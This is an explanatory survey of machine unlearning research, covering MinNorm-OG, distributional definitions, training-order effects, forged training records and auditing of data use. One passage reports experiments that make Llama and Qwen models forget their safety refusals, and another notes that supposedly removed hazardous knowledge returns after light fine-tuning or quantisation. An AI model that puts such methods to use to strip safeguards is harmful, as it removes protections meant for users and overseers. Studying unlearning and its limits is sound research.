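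In nonlinear models, the change Δ must also stay small. Take the model w₁w₂x with a retained example at input 1 and target 1, and let R be |w₁w₂|. Starting from weights (1, 1), the condition allows any change (t, −t), which makes the product 1 − t². R reaches its minimum of 0 at t = 1, where the weights are (2, 0) and the model predicts 0 instead of 1 on the retained example. Block and colleagues give a similar failure in a two-layer linear network and prevent it by adding a penalty on Δ.

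Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, alternates between two steps. It first computes output gradients on a sample of retained examples and finds the Δ that minimises

‖w + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

while staying perpendicular to those gradients. The solution removes a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all the sampled gradients. The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on the retained loss, to repair any errors that the linear approximation caused.

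### How well does it work?

In the first experiment, a small network learned points on a sine curve together with poisoned points whose target was always 1.5. Each method then tried to remove the effect of the poisoned points. The table gives the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve, as a median over 20 trials:

| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
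| Ascent on the forget set | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Descent with added noise | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| Descent and ascent combined | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Descent with an L2 penalty | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG did best throughout, but even a score of 0.84 means a poor fit somewhere on the curve, since a network that always outputs zero would score 1. The score also measures distance from the sine curve rather than from a retrained network, which might differ from the curve between training points.

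The second experiment used red, green and grey copies of images, and the network had to predict both the content and the colour. The retain set contained only grey images, so a network trained on it alone would label everything grey. MinNorm-OG gave the best trade-off between labelling every image grey and recognising the content of grey images, but on CIFAR-10 every method had trouble preserving accuracy on the content.

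In the third experiment, the retained images showed the digits 0 and 1, each always in its own colour, while the forget set contained mismatched colours. A network trained on all the images has to use shape, but colour is enough for the retained images and is easier to learn. After five passes through 1% of the retain set, networks treated with MinNorm-OG classified images by colour with a median accuracy of 100% over five trials. Combined descent and ascent reached 90%, and plain descent reached 60%, where guessing gives 50%. After ten passes, two of the competing methods also reached 100%.

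### Is the simplest model the right target?

The simplest model that fits the retained data may be far from the one retraining would have produced. For example, when the two-weight model starts at (3, 0), deleting its only training example and retraining raises the prediction at (1, 0) from 2.5 to 3. With no data left, the simplest model, the one with the smallest norm, is (0, 0), which predicts 0. This is further from the retrained model's prediction than the original 2.5 was.

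For linear models, one can fix this by letting R be the distance from the initial weights, since gradient descent selects the solution nearest to them. The developer must then keep the initial weights. For large networks, nobody knows which R would reproduce the result of training.

The choice of R also changes the answer. On the line a + b = 2, minimizing the norm gives (1, 1), but minimizing the number of nonzero weights gives a tie between (2, 0) and (0, 2). At the input (1, 0), these three solutions predict 1, 2 and 0, respectively. The untouched model from the earlier example, (0, 2), also has the fewest nonzero weights, so the original problem returns.

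Block and colleagues study a related measure, the number of active hidden units in a two-layer network. They prove that their method can fit the retained data with no more active units than there are retained examples. The surviving units keep the incoming weights they learned from all the data, so the paper's statement that the resulting network shows no trace of the larger dataset is too strong.

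### Matching the distribution of retrained models

A definition based on probability avoids having to choose R. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, discuss the standard version, which Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. For every set of possible weights, it requires

P(retraining lands in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning lands in the set) + δ

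and the same inequality with retraining and unlearning exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures give identical distributions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one than under the other.

The two-weight model can meet this definition exactly. As before, both initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the example at (1, 1) changes only a + b, bringing it to 2. We can delete the example by keeping a − b and replacing a + b with a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The resulting weights have the same distribution as the initial weights, which is also the distribution that retraining on no data gives. Adding mean-zero noise to the trained weights could not do this, because the average of a + b would remain 2.

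Moving to the smallest norm fails the same test. It always returns (0, 0), but retraining has zero probability of landing exactly there, so δ would have to be 1, its largest possible value.

The distributional definition also determines when a developer can leave the model unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the probability that models predict an example's label correctly when trained with the example, minus that probability when trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, since a model is unlikely to predict that label unless it trained on the photograph. If an example has a low score and little effect on other predictions, the original model already resembles one retrained without it.

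### Does the order of training matter?

Developers often train language models in stages, but an unlearning method that uses only the finished weights and the forget set isn't given the order of those stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the order affects unlearning in overparameterised linear regression. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then apply gradient ascent on the same forget set to both. The models' predictions diverge exponentially, so both cannot stay close to the same retrained model.

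We can see this by training the two-weight model from (0, 0) to convergence on one example at a time. If the example to be forgotten, at (1, 0) with target 0, comes last, the weights end at (0, 1). The model then fits that example exactly, so ascent leaves the weights unchanged. If the example comes first, the weights end at (1, 1), the same as retraining without it. Ascent at a learning rate of 0.1 then raises a from 1 to 6.7 in 20 steps.

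Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, with the safety data first, second, third or last, and then tried to make the model forget its refusals. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the safety data had come last. The loss of accuracy on grade-school maths also varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

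These experiments do not measure the distance to a retrained model. Retraining also uses the data in some order, so each model could have its own correct target, and some disagreement between the unlearned models would be legitimate. The theorem's conclusion still holds when ascent runs long enough, because the gap between the unlearned models grows without limit and eventually exceeds the gap between any two fixed targets. The theorem covers only methods that rely on gradients from the forget set, so a method that uses retained data or records of training could do better.

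### What counts as unlearning in a language model?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for reserving the term "unlearning" for cases where the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of examples. Much recent work on language models uses the term for other goals that may be useful, such as teaching a model to refuse questions about a topic.

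Existing benchmarks mix the two goals. TOFU compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and a retrained model give to right and wrong answers, although some later papers use it without the retrained model. WMDP measures only whether accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that refuses every question can do well on such a test and still contain the information. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, restored material that had supposedly been removed.

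Matching a model retrained without the deleted data can also require removing a skill. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and this made the model better at mathematics in general. Blocking the original questions would leave the improvement in place. If a retrained model would lack it, successful unlearning has to remove it. But unlearning a text doesn't always require removing the model's ability to answer questions about it, because a retrained model may still answer them if the same facts appear elsewhere in the retained data.

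Triantafillou and colleagues instead call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about a concept, including from examples outside the forget set. The two papers therefore use "unlearning" for different tasks, but both define their targets by retraining. Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every test, and suggest stating openly what replaces the retrained model, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training. That checkpoint was not trained on the forget set, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

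### Could other data have produced the same weights?

An auditor cannot always tell from a model's final weights which dataset the developer used, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Starting from (0, 0), the two-weight model reaches (1, 1) if it trains on one example at (1, 1) with target 2. It also reaches (1, 1) if it trains on two examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with target 1.

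*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to records of the whole training run. Such a record lists the weights after each step and the batch of examples used in that step. A verifier can repeat the steps and check that the results match the recorded weights, up to small numerical errors. But a dishonest developer can forge a record by keeping the weights and replacing every batch that contains a deleted example with another batch that gives almost the same average gradient.

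Large batches make forging easier because averaging makes their updates more similar. If individual updates have total variance σ², a batch of b independent examples gives an update within a distance r of the mean with probability at least 1 − σ²/(br²). Two large batches are therefore likely to give nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues used random search on a small digit classifier and found replacement batches of 1,000 images that reproduced a training step with an error of about 10⁻⁶.

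They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the training procedure, and that attributing a model's failures to particular data is ill-defined without stronger assumptions about that procedure. The second conclusion needs a qualification, because removing an example has a definite effect if the actual dataset, initial weights and training procedure are known, even if other data could have led to the same weights. Forging prevents an outsider from recovering those facts from the weights.

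*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies forging to membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's behaviour whether its training included a particular example. A developer could dispute such a guess with a forged training record that leaves the example out.

### How easily can a verifier detect forging?

Later work found the known attacks easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated honest training steps to measure how much the results vary due to hardware and software. At standard precision, the differences were at most about 10⁻⁶. When the attacks replaced a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times larger than these differences.

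Replacing a single example in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect, especially late in training. Once the model fits an example well, the example's gradient is close to zero, so any other well-fitted example can take its place. But a forger has to replace the example everywhere it appears, including early in training, when its gradient is still large and it is harder to replace.

The verifier also needs a sensible error threshold. Suliman and colleagues found that honestly computed steps could differ by about 10⁻⁶ between two types of graphics processor, so a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who had used different hardware. Baluta and colleagues had argued for allowing no error, which is possible only if the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds.

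Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study how common suitable replacements are in *The Measure of Deception*. They prove that the volume of data points whose gradient matches a given one within a tolerance τ shrinks roughly like τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance a hundred times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data that statistical tests could detect. A near-duplicate of the deleted example is an exception because it can look ordinary, but in that case retraining without that example would probably have changed the model little.

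All these defences rely on a record of training, so a verifier cannot use them to prove from the final weights alone that the model was not trained on a particular example.

### What can be proved?

Proving that a developer used certain data is also difficult. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, point out that such a proof needs a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate would require models trained in the same way without the data, which outsiders cannot produce for a large model.

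Data owners can avoid the problem by planning ahead. For example, an owner could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and later check which string the model finds most probable. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, that string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Because the owner chose it at random, the false-alarm rate is known without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked data and training text extracted from the model as sound evidence.

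Developers can plan ahead for deletion too. Thudi and colleagues describe a method called SISA, which divides the data into separate parts, trains one network on each part and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network whose part contained it. With ten equal parts, this takes about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain everything. The other networks were never trained on the example, so it doesn't matter how many solutions each of them has. An auditor still has to verify that the developer divided the data as claimed and carried out the retraining.
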